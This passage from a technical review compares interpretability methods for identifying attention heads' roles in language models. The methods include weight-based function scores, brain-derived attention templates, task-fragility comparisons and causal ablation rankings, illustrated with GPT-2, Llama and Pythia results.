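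In GPT-2 small, the method found all the known name-movers and negative name-movers, plus 25 heads with similar functions that earlier work hadn't listed. In GPT-2 Medium, it found 46 more. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that these heads may not take part in the circuits already studied. Like the copy score, the method doesn't account for where a head attends, and its low threshold may also include heads that copy only a few names.

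The method can't identify roles that concern position. A previous-token head has no characteristic word pair, and an S-inhibition head sends information about where "John" is, which has no equivalent in the vocabulary. The method also finds few functions in early layers, whose heads may write in a form that only later layers can use. It is therefore most useful for name-movers and other heads near the output.

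### Learning an attention template

A researcher can learn the expected pattern from heads that seem interesting for another reason, instead of writing it down in advance. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head*, chose heads by their similarity to human brain activity. People and models completed sequences such as "A A A B A A A", where the next item is B. For each of eight kinds of sequence, the researchers averaged recordings from electrodes over the front of the scalp. They scored each head by whether sequences that produced similar brain signals also produced similar outputs from the head.

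They took the 20 highest-scoring of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B and clustered them by where they attended. Heads in one cluster attended more to repeated items, and heads in another attended more to the item that appeared only once. They averaged the attention in each cluster to make a template, called the repetition template or the novelty template. To find matching heads in another model, they removed each head's general preference for certain positions from its attention, then correlated the result with the template. They counted a correlation of at least 0.50 as a match.

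When the researchers clustered the 20 most brain-like heads from scratch in each of 17 models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, the novelty profile appeared in all 17 and the repetition profile in 13. This is weaker evidence of a shared role than it seems, because the profiles are common. On average, 47% of all heads matched the novelty template, so about nine of 20 randomly chosen heads would match it too.

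The researchers then zeroed growing numbers of heads in the order given by each score, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads:

| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss beyond random, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Similarity to brain data | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Match to the repetition template | 11.2 | 15.5% |
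| Match to the novelty template | at most 0.3 | none stands out |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, but much less than removing function-vector heads, which the researchers had selected for their causal effect. Removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. The novelty ranking apparently leaves out important heads, some of which a random set will include by chance.

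In five of the eight kinds of sequence, the item that appears once is also the correct answer. Novelty heads, which the model hardly depends on, therefore often attend to the answer, as name-mover candidates attend to "Mary". Function-vector heads attended to the same item on the same five kinds of sequence, though less consistently. Pinier and colleagues conclude that where a head attends doesn't by itself show whether the model depends on it. A learned template therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary pattern score.

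### Matching heads by the tasks that need them

Two heads might also count as counterparts if the same tasks fail without them. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* with retrieval heads, which find facts in long documents. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight fact-extraction tasks based on American companies' annual reports. In each model, they ranked retrieval heads separately for each task, removed the top heads for one task, and measured accuracy on all eight.

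Within a model, removing the heads for one task usually damaged the other tasks too, which suggests that the tasks rely on a shared set of heads. The tasks whose heads did the most damage when removed from one model were mostly not the tasks whose heads did the most damage in another. After accounting for the number of heads removed, the results in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The ranking of tasks by how easily they were disrupted was somewhat more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared.

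Eight tasks is a small sample for such comparisons. With one value per task, two models' values would have to share about half their variation to reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. A task could also be fragile in several models just because it is hard, so that almost any damage makes their answers wrong. Shared fragility is therefore weak evidence that the models use similar heads.

Anand and colleagues have better evidence that the retrieval heads matter within each model. Restoring these heads' original outputs recovered much of the log-probability lost to ablation, and sometimes nearly all of it. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The heads do carry the answers, but this method compares which tasks ablation harms in each model and doesn't match the heads themselves.

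### Ranking by causal effect first

The remaining option reverses the usual order by first finding the heads whose removal matters and then looking at where they attend. The studies of IOI in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia worked this way, as did Feucht's causal copying scores. The main objection is the amount of compute required.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. One evaluation means running an altered model on a set of test items, here 100 school maths problems. The most thorough search switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose loss hurts performance most, and repeats until five are off. A search with fewer evaluations tests each head once and picks the five whose loss hurts performance most.

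The researchers' own method removes a random subset of heads in each evaluation and uses regression to work out which heads caused the damage:

$$\text{accuracy}_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j$$

$\beta_0$ is the starting accuracy, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if evaluation $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing that head. The regression favours solutions in which most heads have no effect.

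| Search | Evaluations | Fall in maths accuracy after removing the chosen five |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, one head at a time | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| One round | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Random subsets and regression | 100 | 48.4 points |

The regression needs far fewer evaluations, but its list of heads is less reliable than the last column suggests. With 100 evaluations, it found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest in the one-round search, and with 300 it found just over half. Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the damage, so a list that includes both can do well even if the other three are almost arbitrary. The regression also assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, which is false when heads compensate for one another.

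Compute is less of an obstacle for the tasks in most circuit studies. An IOI prompt needs only a single prediction, whereas a maths problem requires the model to write out a solution. Testing all 128 heads of Pythia 1B on 500 IOI prompts would take 64,000 short runs. In much larger models, researchers can use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every head instead of patching them one by one. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found that these estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the results of full patching, and that the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads.

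You can't tell what a head does from a causal ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 1.29 lowered maths accuracy by 81 points, but it also lowered accuracy on coding by 63 points and on general language tests by 38. The researchers call such heads universal and filter them out, which requires testing the model on other tasks too. They could point to roles for heads 16.21 and 15.13 only because Nikankin and colleagues had found in 2024 that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

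A researcher can name a head's role afterwards by reading its attention pattern, but every head has some strongest pattern, so someone looking at five important heads will probably find a plausible role for each. The named role is a hypothesis that needs its own test, such as blocking the head's attention to the supposed target or patching its connection to the next head in the chain.

### Which methods find heads that pattern scores miss?

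The heads that attention screens are known to miss or mislabel make a useful test. Only weight-based function scores and causal rankings have a good chance of correcting any of these errors:

| Head | Problem for an attention screen | Would weight-based function scores help? | Would a causal ranking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 in GPT-2 small | Looks like a name-mover but lowers the logit of "Mary" | Yes, they show that it suppresses names | Yes, removing it raises the logit of "Mary" |
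| 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium | Looks like an S-inhibition head but acts directly on the logits | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, path patching found it |
| 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Looks like an ordinary previous-token head but carries information about the block | No, the vocabulary can't express this | It would show that the head matters but not why |
| Backup name-movers in GPT-2 small | Some attend to both names or mainly to the subject | Probably, if they copy names | Often not, unless the main name-movers are also missing |

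Causal ranking works better for finding unfamiliar heads because it doesn't depend on a list of expected patterns or word pairs. For roles near the output, weight-based function scores are the better supplement to an attention screen, because they measure what a head writes, which attention patterns don't show. They also work across models and take almost no compute. A head that attends to "Mary" and has weights that copy names is a much stronger name-mover candidate than a head that meets only one of these conditions, though it may still be redundant.

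The other methods mostly replace one difficulty with another. Researchers can use the projection kernel to choose which connections to test within a model, but they still have to match the heads between models. Templates use a pattern learned from data instead of one written down by a researcher, but both kinds of pattern need the same ablations afterwards. Comparing fragile tasks avoids the question of which heads correspond.
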